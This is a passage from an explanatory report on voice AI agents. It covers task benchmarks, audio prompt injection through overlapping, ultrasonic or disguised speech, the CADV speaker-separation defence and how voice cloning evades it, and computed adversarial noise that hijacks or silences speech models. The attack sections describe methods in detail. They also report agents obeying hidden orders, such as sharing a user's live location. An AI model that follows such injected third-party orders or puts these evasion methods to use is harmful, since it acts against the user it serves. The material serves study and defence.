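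Mishearing caused only a third of the failures even in the second group, but it often happened while the agent was checking the caller's identity. Agents got names and email addresses wrong even when callers spelled them out, and without a successful identity check they could do nothing else. Agents' reasoning also got worse as calls became messier. For example, an agent might complete one part of a request and forget the others.

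Delay hardly appears in the table, partly because the test leaves out most of it. The researchers acknowledge that the tools respond instantly and that the caller is more patient than a real one. Slow tools and repeated orders would give an agent more chances to fail.

### EVA-Bench and the timing benchmarks

Researchers at the software company ServiceNow published *EVA-Bench* in May 2026. It covers 213 scenarios in airline service, healthcare personnel administration and IT support, and it tested 12 systems, including cascades and speech-to-speech models. To pass on accuracy, an agent must leave the database in the correct state, stay faithful to the facts and policies, and pronounce important details correctly. A separate experience score covers timing, brevity and progress through the call.

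No system passed more than half of its trials on accuracy and also more than half on experience. Bogavelli and colleagues also repeated each scenario, and they distinguish an agent's peak performance (succeeding at least once in several attempts) from its reliable performance (succeeding every time). On accuracy, the median difference between the two was 44 percentage points.

Ordinary inconsistency can produce a gap that large. An agent with a 70 percent chance of completing a transfer has a 97 percent chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts, but only a 34 percent chance of succeeding all three times. A bank needs the agent to complete the transfer on the first attempt for nearly every customer.

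Noise and accents also reduced scores in *EVA-Bench*, by an average of up to 31 percentage points depending on the system and measure. Its perturbations are easier to interpret than those in *τ-Voice* because *EVA-Bench* can change a caller's accent without changing their personality.

Other benchmarks tell us more about timing but less about task completion. FD-Bench has 293 simulated conversations with 1,200 interruptions, about four per conversation. Full-Duplex-Bench-v2 uses an automated examiner that leads the agent through a series of goals at either a fast or a slow pace. Its tasks include everyday situations, corrections, keeping track of people and things, and safety. If a model succeeds at the slow pace but fails at the fast one, it has a timing problem that an average score would hide. But *τ-Voice* notes that these benchmarks use scripted scenarios without real tool calls against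 a database.

The third version, by Lin and colleagues, does include tool calls, but each test is a single request.

### Are simulated callers valid?

A call can fail because the simulated caller forgets its instructions. In the error analysis above, the caller made the first critical error in 14 of 91 failed calls (15 percent), and the March scores count such calls as the agent's failures. If the caller made the first critical error in 21 percent of all clean-audio failures, as it did in the first group, it would account for about 10 of the 49 points xAI's agent lost. The agent might have failed some of those calls anyway, so its true score would be between 51 and 61 percent.

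*EVA-Bench* checks every conversation before scoring it and repeats any in which the caller strays from the script. Across four systems, it repeated 12.0 percent of trials, nearly always because of the caller's behaviour rather than its speech. Seven human reviewers judged 50 of the airline calls and found the caller realistic, natural-sounding and faithful to its goal in all of them. This is reassuring about the calls that pass the check, but discarding the others could still inflate an agent's score if its own confusing answers led the caller off script.

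The simulated caller in *τ-Voice* also has an easier time than a person would. It reads a transcript of the agent's words instead of hearing them, so background noise can't stop it from understanding the agent. Reviewers found the agent's speech intelligible in all 91 calls, so this shortcut is acceptable when the voice is clear, but not when the customer is somewhere noisy, such as in traffic.

Simulated time is a more serious limitation for measuring delay. The test can pause its clock while GPT-4.1 decides what the caller should say, which makes precise timing possible. The researchers inserted 5 s delays on the caller's side and saw no ill effects on the agents, but this doesn't show how people respond to a slow agent. In Popoca Moran and colleagues' test, GPT-Live's own timestamps left out an extra 1.6 s of delay. A person may start talking again during that time, but the delay doesn't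 exist for a simulated caller whose clock follows the audio.

The small number of repeated runs adds further uncertainty. For a full set of 278 tasks, with the three domains weighted equally, the margin of error is about 6 points for a score near 50 percent, so the 2-point lead of xAI's agent over OpenAI's in clean audio could be due to chance. But chance doesn't explain all the variation in results. Stanford AIMS Lab's *tau-Voice* fitted a simple statistical model to 8,382 results, using only the agent's ability, the difficulty of the task and the test condition. Given one success and one failure from held-out results, the model assigned the success a higher probability about 85 percent of the time.

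Different testers' results can also differ by more than chance would explain. Sierra's account of *τ-Voice* reports 67 percent for xAI's Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 in April 2026. Artificial Analysis measured 52.1 percent for the same model in May, according to BestHub's *First End‑to‑End Voice Agent Benchmark Shows Grok Leads with 52% Real‑World Success*. The two testers' figures for OpenAI's first GPT-Realtime model are almost identical, at about 30 percent, so the benchmark itself seems repeatable. The 15-point difference more likely comes from the settings for Grok or a change in the model.

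Tests with human callers offer a partial check on results from simulated ones. In Artificial Analysis' Speech Agent Arena, people call two unnamed agents with the same request, such as booking a dental check-up, and an agent succeeds if it makes the correct final tool call. On 24 August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a success rate of 91.5 percent for GPT-Realtime-2.1 at its high setting. The same model scores 45.7 percent in the company's version of *τ-Voice*. Simulated callers don't necessarily explain the gap, because the Arena's tasks are much simpler and its grading excludes calls in which the person abandoned the assigned task. But an agent can succeed on more than 90 percent of calls with real people and still do poorly on longer tasks. The gap is even wider for Gemini 3.8 Live, which scores 94.6 percent in the Arena and 30.1 percent in *τ-Voice*.

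### Scores since March 2026

The best voice agent result in Sierra's own tests rose from 30 percent in August 2025 to 67 percent in April 2026, passing GPT-4.1's 54 percent. Sierra credits the last jump, of 29 points in about two months, to a voice model that reasons before it acts. On 10 September, OpenAI announced that GPT-Live-1, with GPT-6 Astra as its background model, ranked first. The table gives later results from Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*, as of December 2026.

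| Agent | Tasks completed | Time to first audio |
|---|---|---|
| Phonic 1.1 (High) | 82.8% | 0.80 s |
| Gemini 4 Live (High) | 75.0% | 0.39 s |
| GPT-Live-1 with Astra | 74.5% | 1.34 s |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 71.6% | 0.81 s |
| GPT-Live-1 with Sol | 59.3% | 1.24 s |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 (High) | 45.7% | 1.21 s |
| Deepslate Opal | 17.5% | 0.44 s |

GPT-Live-1.1 has no entry.

The test changed between March and December, so the rise from 38 percent to 82.8 percent may not be due only to better agents. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology* describes τ-Voice 2.0, which uses 50 tasks in each domain, GPT-5.5 as the caller and three trials. Calls in which the caller contradicts its instructions are discarded and repeated. The company warns that scores from the two versions are not comparable. Its summary table doesn't label the version, and the figures for several older models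 match those from May, so the column may mix the two. The 85 percent for GPT-5 comes from the first version, so it can't be used to judge how close the newest voice agents are to text performance.

GPT-Live-1 also runs under special settings. Its voice model gets extra instructions to hand reasoning and tool calls to the background model, and its simulated caller generates speech in real time. A half-point difference between GPT-Live-1 and Gemini 4 Live is no basis for choosing between them.

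The two GPT-Live-1 entries are more informative because they share these settings. Replacing Sol at low reasoning effort with Astra at medium effort raised the score by 15.2 points, even though the same model listened to the caller. This fits the March error analysis, in which wrong reasoning was at least as common as mishearing. Response speed is a poor predictor of task completion. Gemini 4 Live and Deepslate Opal start speaking within 0.05 s of each other, but one completes more than four times as many tasks as the other.

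Stronger reasoning cannot recover a letter that the agent misheard. Artificial Analysis now tests for this separately with τ-Entity, in which an agent phones a customer to collect one missing detail, such as a name, phone number or medication. The agent must record the detail exactly in three calls: one under regular conditions, one with heavy noise on the line and one with heavy distortion of the speech. It fails the task if it gets a single character wrong in any of the three.

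## Third-party instructions mixed into the user's speech

An agent can record every character correctly and still do the wrong thing, if somebody other than the user spoke them. In concurrent audio injection, a third party's instruction reaches the microphone while the user is speaking. Suppose the bank customer says "Send two hundred euros to Anna" while a loudspeaker across the room says "and raise the transfer limit". The microphone records the sum of the two sounds:

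recording(t) = user(t) + other(t)

At each moment t, the recording holds a single number, which doesn't show how much of the sound came from the customer. A person in the room would know that someone else gave the second order, from the direction of the sound and from knowing the customer's voice, but the agent has to infer this from the mixed audio.

### One stream for users and bystanders

Text agents are partly protected against mistaking a third party's instructions for the user's. The software around them labels the developer's instructions, the user's message and any retrieved documents separately, although a model may still obey an instruction hidden in a document. In a voice agent, everything the microphone picks up is labeled as coming from the user.

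The software developer Simon Willison calls this mixing of data and instructions the "cardinal sin" of language models and the root cause of prompt injection, in which text that a model should only process takes control of it. In one example on his weblog, which involves no attacker, an OpenAI audio model asked to read aloud the question "What is the capital of Italy" would often say "Rome" instead. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe that the problem is particularly pronounced in audio, which can be data and instruction at once. Their paper, *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, studies attacks computed with access to a model's weights.

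A model could still detect the second speaker from the change of voice, but current models make little use of this cue. *Still Between Us?* (Lee, Song et al., 2026) tested five speech models on requests that a bystander interrupts. In one example, a user asks "Should we order the new pasta?" and a bystander says "No, let's just get the usual". The models tended to treat the two speakers as one, and they handled the bystander as intended in only 19 to 24 percent of cases.

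Lee and colleagues also played the models pairs of recordings with the same words, one with two voices and one with a single voice. GPT-4o's audio model's answers to the two were almost the same, scoring 0.93 on a measure of word overlap where 1 means identical.

Qwen2.5-Omni improved little when it was told that several people were in the room and even whether to use or ignore the interruption. Correct handling rose from 24 to 37 percent, mostly because the model began ignoring second sentences indiscriminately.

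Training worked much better, raising the figure to 83 percent, and from 17 to 60 percent on 100 real recordings. But the first version recognised interruptions by their wording, so it wrongly detected a second speaker in 86 percent of single-voice recordings worded like interruptions. Adding training examples in which one person speaks both parts made it rely on the voice instead and cut this error to 16 percent.

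This training addresses confusion but not the question of who has the authority to instruct the agent. Lee and colleagues want the model to accept a bystander's useful correction, which is reasonable when friends order dinner together. In a bank call, the agent should refuse a stranger's correction even if it sounds useful.

### From hidden commands to ultrasound

Attacks on voice assistants predate language-model agents. Researchers first distorted spoken commands until people could not understand them but speech recognisers could still transcribe them. These "hidden" commands were audible, so a user might notice a strange noise and become suspicious.

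Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, removed the noise by moving the command into ultrasound, above the range of human hearing. This should not work, because speech recognisers expect ordinary speech and devices filter out ultrasound. It works because microphones and their amplifiers are slightly non-linear, meaning that their output is not exactly proportional to the incoming sound. A simple model is

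output = a × input + b × input²

where a and b are constants of the device. The squared term creates frequencies that were absent from the input. Two inaudible tones that lie 1 kHz apart, for instance, produce an audible-range tone of 1 kHz inside the microphone. An attacker can shape ultrasound so that these by-products add up to a spoken sentence. The device's filter comes too late in the chain to help, since by then the sentence lies in the same range as real speech.

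Zhang and colleagues tested 16 devices, from phones to a car, and seven speech recognition systems. Their attacks included starting a video call on an iPhone and changing the navigation in an Audi. Most phones had to be within a few tens of centimetres of the source, though an Amazon Echo responded at 1.65 m. A parallel study, *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017), reports success in every trial on an Android phone at 3 m and in 80 percent of trials on an Echo at 2 m. Later researchers reached 7.6 m with an array of ultrasonic loudspeakers, according to *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019).

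Newer hardware is still vulnerable to inaudible commands. In *SUAD*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) sent such commands through solid materials and activated the assistants on six smartphones in more than 89.8 percent of attempts. They also built a defence that blocked over 98 percent of these commands by emitting ultrasound to garble them without affecting normal speech. In *Sirens' Whisper*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) used ordinary loudspeakers to deliver long spoken prompts to commercial language models at frequencies near the upper limit of hearing. They note that small changes in position or angle strongly affect this kind of channel, which makes an attack on a moving phone less predictable.

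Most of these attacks were designed for a quiet device waiting for a short command. A real-time agent in an open session needs no wake word and can act on almost any sentence, which makes the attacker's task easier. But the attacker's sound has to compete with the user's voice.

### Orders hidden under the user's voice

In *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents follow a third party's order that overlaps with the user's speech. The attacker has black-box access, so they cannot see the model's weights, its instructions or the logic of its tools. They can only play sound near the device, and they do not know exactly when the user will speak.

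Their benchmark, AudioAgentSecurity, has 2,160 attack recordings in eight scenarios, including finance, smart homes, navigation and private data. In the finance example, the user asks to pay a water bill while the hidden order tells the agent to approve all transfer requests. The ten methods of disguise fall into three families:

- **Inaudible**: ultrasonic and other very high-frequency commands.
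- **Audible but hard to understand**: speech distorted to resemble clicks, noise or whispering.
- **Audible but easy to ignore or misunderstand**: speech that is speeded up, or in a dialect or foreign language.

Liu and colleagues also adjusted the loudness and length of the instructions to make them more likely to work despite overlapping with the user's speech, and opened them with phrases that imitate a new task or a system notice. Average success ranged from 19.72 to 60.79 percent, depending on which of six types of phrase they used.

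Eleven agents ran in a sandbox with more than 50 simulated tools. An attack counted as a success if the agent's response and tool calls followed the attacker's instruction. The table compares how often attacks on each agent succeeded with how often the agent completed the user's own task, before and during the attacks.

| Agent | Attack success | User's task completed, no attack | User's task completed, under attack |
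|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.10% | 93.0% | 41.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.70% | 82.0% | 36.8% |
| Qwen-Omni-Turbo | 56.40% | 79.5% | 26.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 55.55% | 82.0% | 26.3% |
| Fun-Audio-Chat | 53.05% | 87.5% | 20.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.50% | 65.5% | 23.2% |
| GPT-4o Audio | 49.60% | 83.0% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3-Omni-Flash | 45.10% | 93.5% | 34.6% |
| MiMo-Audio | 44.30% | 66.5% | 12.7% |
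| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 32.85% | 61.5% | 16.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 26.95% | 42.0% | 10.1% |

Gemini 3 Pro's success rates for the attacker and the user add up to 110 percent, so it must have carried out both instructions in at least 10 percent of trials. For the high-frequency attacks, that share was at least 37.5 percent. These cases are the hardest for a user to notice because the agent still does what the user asked.

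For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the two rates add up to only 37 percent, so it followed neither instruction in at least 63 percent of trials. Its low attack success rate therefore reflects confusion more than resistance to the attack.

The whispered orders succeeded in only 5.77 percent of trials on average, but the agents completed the user's task in just 22.55 percent of trials, compared with about 76 percent without an attack. The extra sound apparently disrupted many requests even when the attack failed.

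### Does better hearing make an agent easier to hijack?

Liu and colleagues suggest that advanced models are vulnerable because they process sound better. Across the 11 agents, attack success rises with performance on the user's own task, with a correlation of about 0.79, or about 0.63 without Flash-Lite, the weakest agent. But completing a task also takes reasoning and correct tool calls, and an agent that is bad at these will fail at the attacker's task as well as the user's.

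Dividing each agent's attack success rate by its success rate on the user's task without an attack roughly corrects for differences in capability. This gives 74 percent for Gemini 3 Pro and 64 percent for Flash-Lite, so the gap shrinks from 42 points to 10. Much of the weaker model's apparent safety is therefore due to its failing at tasks in general. The correction assumes that the attacker's instructions are about as hard to carry out as the user's.

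The results for individual methods are better evidence of how well the models hear. Gemini 3 Pro followed 92 percent of the ultrasonic instructions and Flash-Lite followed 64.5 percent, a ratio of about 1.4. When the instructions had a scrambled frequency spectrum, the rates were 66 and 4 percent. If the models differed only in their skill with tools, the ratio should have stayed roughly the same. Gemini 3 Pro seems to recover words from distorted audio that Flash-Lite cannot use.

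Qwen3-Omni-Flash, an apparent counterexample, completed as many of the user's tasks as Gemini 3 Pro but followed far fewer of the attacker's orders. This may be because it is worse at understanding distorted speech, which a test with clear speech would not reveal. It followed 30.5 percent of the orders in sped-up speech, compared with Gemini's 78.5 percent, and 26.5 percent of those in scrambled speech, compared with Gemini's 66 percent. The gap was much smaller for ultrasonic orders, of which Qwen followed 81.5 percent.

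*Evaluating Robustness of Large Audio Language Models to Audio Injection* (Hou, He and colleagues, 2025) tested five models by inserting unwanted sounds and instructions into their audio input. Models that scored higher on an instruction-following test were generally less resistant to these attacks, while models that scored higher on a safety test were more resistant. However, the better instruction followers were slightly more resistant to sounds without words, such as running water. Five models are too few to establish either relation, and no model did well against every type of attack. GPT-4o's audio model was almost unaffected by biased background speech but was among the weakest at rejecting inserted instructions.

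Better speech recognition thus probably allows more kinds of disguised instructions to work, but it doesn't explain why an agent follows them. Every agent in Liu and colleagues' test followed most of the ultrasonic instructions. Using a model with poor speech recognition would be a bad defence because it would also misunderstand more of the user's requests.

### From sound files to a real phone

The sandbox results depend partly on another language model, Qwen-Max, which compared each agent's behaviour with and without the attack and helped to classify the outcome. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this automated judge may be biased. Qwen-Max also belongs to the same model family as three of the agents it judged. The voices were synthetic. Gemini 3 Pro, the agent against which the attacks succeeded most often, had helped to write the orders.

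Some of the simulated tools would also be unusual in a real product, such as one that corrupts all of a user's media files and another that removes the limit on bank transactions. Liu and colleagues caution that a tool call in the sandbox doesn't prove that a deployed agent would carry out the same action.

The benchmark's average success rate of 81.55 percent for ultrasonic commands cannot show how often such a command gets through a real microphone. Digital audio sampled at the usual 44.1 kHz contains nothing above about 22 kHz, as Zhang and colleagues explained in 2017. Playing a file directly into a model also bypasses the microphone, whose non-linearity turns the ultrasound into speech. The figure is better evidence of how a model responds to a command that has already become ordinary-sounding speech.

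For that reason, the tests with real sound in a room carry more weight. With the source half a metre away, average success across all ten methods fell from 69 percent directly in front of the device to 28 percent at a right angle to it. Inaudible attacks weakened more with distance than foreign speech did. A foreign-language command worked in 10 of 12 cases at distances of 2 to 5 m on three unnamed models. On one model it failed at 3 m but worked at 4 and 5 m, which suggests that chance plays a large part in such a small test.

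Precise timing was not critical to the attack. In an analysis of 22,000 runs on mixed recordings, attack success stayed stable or rose as the third-party instruction covered more of the user's speech. The completion rate for the user's task often fell below 20 percent when the instruction covered more than three quarters of that speech.

Liu and colleagues also attacked a commercial device, the Doubao AI Smartphone, while 20 volunteers used it to ask about the weather and plan a route. The volunteers did not know when an attack would come. Inaudible commands succeeded about 60 percent of the time, and few volunteers noticed them. Distorted sounds such as pulses often worked but attracted attention. When the commands were in a dialect or foreign language, volunteers tended to notice a voice but not understand it.

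In one demonstration, the phone shared its user's live location and sent the link to the attacker by text message. This is the strongest evidence that the attack can cause harm outside a sandbox, although the inaudible version used laboratory equipment that would be hard to hide in a café. The 20 volunteers all came from the researchers' own laboratory and were between 20 and 40 years old. They made 600 judgements in total, which is weaker evidence about the public than one judgement from each of 600 people would be.

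None of the 11 agents was GPT-Live. OpenAI says its safety testing of that model covered impersonation and audio-specific perturbations, but it gives no success rate for third-party instructions. The voice model may be better at ignoring a bystander, but if the bystander's words get into a request that it delegates to a text model, the text model can't use the voices to tell who said what.

### Separating the voices again

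Liu and colleagues propose a defence called Cascaded Audio Decoupling and Verification (CADV), which examines the sound before it reaches the agent. It needs no recording of the user's voice in advance. The defence works in three steps:

1. A neural network splits the recording into two tracks, one for the dominant voice and one for whatever else it finds. If the second track is too quiet relative to the first, CADV ignores it.
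2. Another network converts each track into a list of numbers that represents the speaker's voice. CADV compares the two lists and flags the second track if the voices are too different.
3. A speech recogniser transcribes the second track. CADV discards laughter, interjections and very short fragments, and treats the rest as a possible command.

The comparison in the second step uses cosine similarity:

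similarity = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

Here u and v are the two lists of numbers, treated as vectors. The result is 1 if they point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. The threshold varies with the relative loudness of the tracks, because the numbers are less reliable for a faint voice. CADV blocks the input only if the second track is loud enough, appears to come from a different speaker and contains meaningful words.

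The table shows average attack success before and after adding the defence.

| Disguise | Without CADV | With CADV |
|---|---|---|
| Ultrasonic | 81.55% | 33.95% |
| Pulses | 75.50% | 25.09% |
| Foreign language | 72.36% | 29.00% |
| High frequency | 70.55% | 2.32% |
| Dialect | 56.18% | 18.82% |
| Noise texture | 48.95% | 6.18% |
| Speeded up | 42.32% | 20.36% |
| Scrambled spectrum | 32.95% | 2.32% |
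| Inverted spectrum | 7.59% | 0.68% |
| Whisper | 5.77% | 0.55% |

CADV lowers the average attack success rate across all methods from about 49 to 14 percent. But an attacker can choose the most effective method, which still succeeds about a third of the time, and more than four in ten of the ultrasonic attacks that used to work still do. On Qwen3-Omni-Flash, CADV also reduced attack success more than two defences that only add warnings to the agent's instructions. This agrees with Lee and colleagues' finding that instructions alone don't teach a model to tell speakers apart.

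How often CADV blocks harmless requests depends on where the user is. Liu and colleagues mixed 200 harmless requests with each of six background recordings. CADV blocked none at a station, 0.5 percent in street traffic, 1 percent on a bus, 1.5 percent in a park, 14 percent in a cafeteria, and 35 percent in a small meeting room with several people talking.

These false alarms occur because the third step checks whether the second voice says something meaningful, not whether it gives the agent an order. A colleague's remark, such as "The report is due on Tuesday", can pass all three tests and trigger one. A customer who makes 20 requests in a cafeteria would have about three blocked.

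Real attacks are probably rare, so most alarms would likely be false. Suppose 10 of 10,000 requests in a cafeteria contain an injected command. Even if CADV caught all 10, it would also block about 1,400 harmless requests, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. Liu and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm a suspicious request, but acknowledge that this still makes the agent less convenient to use. They leave the balance between detection, delay and energy use on a phone to future work.

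CADV also depends on overlapping speech. If an attacker speaks alone while the customer is thinking, the recording may contain only one voice, and without a stored sample of the customer's voice, CADV has nothing to compare it with.

### When the second voice sounds like the user

CADV relies on an injected order coming from a different speaker. An attacker can get around this by replaying a recording of the user or imitating the user's voice with speech synthesis. The two tracks then produce similar lists of numbers, so the second step raises no flag and the order goes through, even if the third step would have clearly identified it as a command. Liu and colleagues name both cases as limitations and did not test attackers who adapt in this way.

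Lowering the tolerance for similar voices would catch some imitations, but it would also flag more cases where the separation network splits one person's speech across both tracks or where an echo of the user's voice ends up in the second track.

Imitating a voice no longer requires a long recording made in advance. *Injected and Leaked* (2026) describes an attacker who overhears a telephone call, clones one speaker's voice from it and inserts a synthetic sentence in that voice during the call. The target is the person at the other end, not a voice agent, but the same imitation would undermine a defence that relies on telling voices apart. Even without cloning, a weak check can accept a voice that happens to resemble the user's. In the DolphinAttack experiments, 35 of 89 synthetic voices activated a copy of Siri trained to respond to a different one.

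Comparing voices with a sample that the user recorded earlier would detect an attacker who speaks alone, but not a replay or clone of the user's voice. Identifying the speaker also doesn't establish what that person is allowed to request. Both holders of a joint account might be allowed to send money, while a visitor might only be allowed to ask for the time. *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents* (2026), a survey of tests for voice agents, lists this as an open problem. It describes MSI-Bench, a benchmark that specifies the expected tool calls for each speaker. It also proposes adding rules about who may authorise an action and who may hear the result. On the question of who may hear what, *Protecting Bystander Privacy via Selective Hearing in Audio LLMs* (2025) tests whether a model refuses to reveal what people near the user have said.

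## Noise computed to control or silence the model

The third-party orders in the previous section were speech, even when people could not recognise them as such. An attacker with access to a model's weights can instead compute a faint, wordless noise that makes a chosen output likely. In the bank call, the customer would notice at most a little noise on the line, while the agent would respond as if somebody had said "raise the transfer limit". CADV would probably miss this noise because it looks for a second voice saying something meaningful.

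### How the search works

A model turns sound into output by arithmetic. Anyone who has the weights can work out how a tiny change to any number in a recording would change the probability of any output. The search repeats four steps, often thousands of times:

1. Run the model on the recording with the added sound.
2. Calculate, for every number in the added sound, whether raising or lowering it would make the target output more likely.
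3. Move all the numbers slightly in the helpful direction.
4. Reduce whatever now exceeds the loudness limit.

Four seconds of audio at the usual rate for speech models contain 64,000 such numbers, so a great many changes that are individually inaudible can add up to a large effect. In general form, the attacker looks for the added sound δ that solves

maximise the average of log P(target | A(x + δ), c), with δ below the loudness limit

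Here x is the user's speech, c is the rest of the conversation, and A is whatever happens to the sound on its way to the model, such as echoes. A sound computed for one recording of x may fail on every other recording. Averaging over many speakers gives a universal sound, which the attacker can reuse, and averaging over many simulated distortions gives one that can still work when played through a loudspeaker in a room. Adding speakers or distortions makes the search harder, because a single sound has to work in more situations.

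An attacker who only wants to make the model's answers worse, not choose what they say, alters the speech so that the model's internal representation of it differs as much as possible from that of the clean speech.

### The masking threshold

The simplest loudness limit caps the size of every number in δ. This matches human hearing poorly, because a faint hiss is obvious in a pause and inaudible under a loud vowel. A louder sound hides a quieter one at nearby frequencies, and for a short time before and after it. The masking threshold, θ(t, f), estimates how strong an added sound can be in each slice of time t and band of frequency f before a listener notices it. MP3 compression relies on the same effect to discard detail that nobody would miss. The attacker's limit becomes

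power of δ at (t, f) ≤ η² × θ(t, f)

The factor η sets the margin, which researchers express in decibels as 20 × log₁₀ η. At 0 dB the added sound may reach the threshold everywhere, and at −20 dB its power is at most a hundredth of the threshold.

The threshold is an estimate, and people in earlier listening tests could still detect some sounds below it. Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, therefore lowered it by 12 dB or more. Fifteen audio and multimedia researchers then tried to tell altered clips from clean ones and were right 59 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing. The difference was not statistically significant, though accuracy varied widely between listeners and clips.

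Masking also depends on the speech that hides the noise. An attacker who alters a finished recording can calculate the masking threshold exactly, but one who plays noise into a live conversation has to guess when the customer will pause and leave it unmasked.

### Computed noise through a loudspeaker

Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025) ran the clearest test with real equipment in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*. They computed noises that made Qwen2-Audio, an open model that takes in speech and writes text, produce its wake phrase, either alone or followed by an order to delete calendar events or to send money. When fed to the model as files, the noises worked every time, across 12 combinations of phrase, length and loudness.

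The researchers then played noises from a laptop, recorded them with an iPhone and gave the recordings to the model. A noise computed without simulated distortions never worked. Adding one combination of distortions to the search raised success to 70 percent, and adding the full set raised it to 100 percent. Each percentage comes from ten outputs that differed in the model's random choices, so it is weak evidence of how well the noise would work in different rooms.

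In these trials the model received only the noise, without any user speech. An attack counted as successful if the target phrase appeared in the model's output, and no money was actually transferred. Sadasivan and colleagues acknowledge that a real assistant may have a separate wake-word detector or ask for a password before a transfer.

A second set of noises was meant to disrupt the user's own requests. On 2,000 short speech clips, random noise changed the model's transcripts by 21 percent (measured as word error rate), while computed noise with the same peak level changed them by 55 percent. At a tenth of that level, the gap narrowed to 21 versus 28 percent. The effect also appeared in recordings made through the air. In one successful example, "Peter, crouching in the front seat, saw nothing" became "Peter, look at the front of this dino".

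The recorded wake-phrase noise still worked every time, even when the model was told to ignore background noise. Changing the recording's sample rate, or compressing and restoring it with the neural audio codec EnCodec, cut the attack's success rate to zero. Sadasivan and colleagues warn that an attacker who expects such processing can account for it when searching for effective noise, and results on a Moshi-style agent support this. That agent passes all incoming sound through a neural codec, and attackers who included the codec in their calculations still succeeded most of the time.

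### Noise that works whatever the user says

A third-party attacker usually doesn't know what the user will ask. AudioHijack, the attack in Chen and colleagues' paper on hijacking audio models, therefore searches for sounds that work on average across many sample requests. It also favors sounds that draw the model's attention (the weight it gives each part of its input) away from the user's request. On the model Voxtral Mini, sounds computed for a single request worked on 18 to 65 percent of new requests, depending on the goal. Averaging over many requests raised this to at least 77 percent.

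The attacker alters a recording the user gives the assistant, such as an online video to summarise, or speaks as a participant in an online meeting the assistant is following. The attacker does not change the user's own instruction. AudioHijack hides the change by reshaping the recording to resemble ordinary room echo. Chen and colleagues chose not to hide noise below the masking threshold because earlier work had shown that simple filters can remove it.

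They tested the attack on 13 models, using requests that the search had not used. Its average success rate was between 79 and 96 percent for six kinds of misbehaviour, from refusing to help to misusing tools. SpeechGPT was the exception, at 15 to 42 percent for the kinds tested on it. It represents sound with only 1,000 codes, which leaves the attacker fewer ways to steer it.

Three of the models could call tools, and the attack made them search the web, download a file, or read the calendar and email its contents to the attacker. Voxtral Mini completed the calendar task in only 59 percent of trials because, after reading the calendar, it often asked the user to confirm before sending the email. This gave the user a chance to stop the leak.

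Computing the sound for a 15-second stretch of a longer clip took between half an hour and two hours on two graphics processors. The attack therefore suits an advertisement or a posted video better than an improvised intrusion into a call. Its success rate fell from 97 percent in a one-minute clip to 58 percent in a ten-minute one, but doubling the length of the altered stretch raised it to 89 percent.

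Warnings were again a weak defence. Including examples of injected instructions in the model's prompt lowered the attack's success rate by less than 7 percentage points for most goals, and asking the model to check its own answer exposed only 28 percent of attacks. A detector that examined the model's attention caught 93 percent. When the attacker reduced the attack's effect on attention, the detector caught 69 percent, and the attack's success rate fell by at most 10 points. Companies that use a model through an API usually cannot inspect its attention, so this check would usually have to be run by the model's provider.

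### Sounds that silence a model

Language models and many speech recognisers produce a special marker when their output is complete. In *Muting Whisper*, Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024) searched for a sound that would make this marker the most likely first output, so that Whisper would end the transcript before writing a word. They computed a separate 0.64-second burst, similar to static, for each of eight Whisper versions. Each burst silenced its version for more than 97 percent of the speech samples it preceded. The attack failed mostly on long recordings, but even then the transcripts became shorter, falling from an average of 43 words to 25 for a medium-sized version.

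Larger models took longer sounds to silence. *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2025) found that a 0.64-second sound never silenced Qwen2-Audio, while a 1.6-second sound silenced it for about 95 percent of samples and a 3.2-second sound for practically all of them. The same 3.2-second sound, computed on English speech, silenced the model for 92 percent of French samples and 74 percent of German ones.

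The way a model picks its words also affects how often it falls silent. IBM's Granite-Speech fell silent on 98.5 percent of samples when it always took the most likely next word, and on 46 percent when it compared several candidate sentences under a setting that favours longer ones.

Ma and colleagues also made the effect depend on the speaker's gender or language. One sound silenced Qwen2-Audio for 92.2 percent of recordings of women and 14.7 percent of recordings of men. Another silenced it for 92.6 percent of Chinese speech and no English speech. A company that tested its agent only with voices the sound rarely silences could miss such an attack.

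Silencing the recogniser at the right moment in the bank call could remove "no, to checking" and leave the original transfer in place, which is more serious than an agent that doesn't respond. The sound would have to come just before the speech it suppresses and in the same audio segment. A voice activity detector might cut the noise out of that segment. In both papers, the noise was computed using the weights of the attacked model and joined to the speech digitally.

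### Speech that has not happened yet

An attacker tailoring a sound to live speech also faces a latency problem, because a word is over by the time the computer has analysed it. *Hearing the Unspoken* (Xie, Cullen et al., 2026) addresses this with a language model that predicts the next few words from the speech so far, and a second network trained to turn the speech and the prediction into a disruptive noise. On Wav2Vec 2.0, an open speech recogniser, the noise raised the word error rate from 2 to 35.6 percent while staying 20 dB below the speech.

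That figure assumes that the noise starts the instant the attacker stops listening, but the system needs an average of 0.6 s to produce it. With a delay of 0.5 s, the error rate averaged about 19 percent over the four lengths of speech Xie and colleagues tested. A version without any text reached about 17 percent, so little of the benefit of prediction remained. A universal noise, prepared in advance without using the speaker's words, still produced an error rate of 14 percent.

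The prediction also seems to need little accuracy, since replacing the prediction with a transcript of the words that actually followed usually weakened the attack. Xie and colleagues conclude that having some text helps, even if it doesn't match what the speaker says next. They tested only digital files and tried to cause errors in general, which is easier than producing a chosen command.

### Models the attacker cannot inspect

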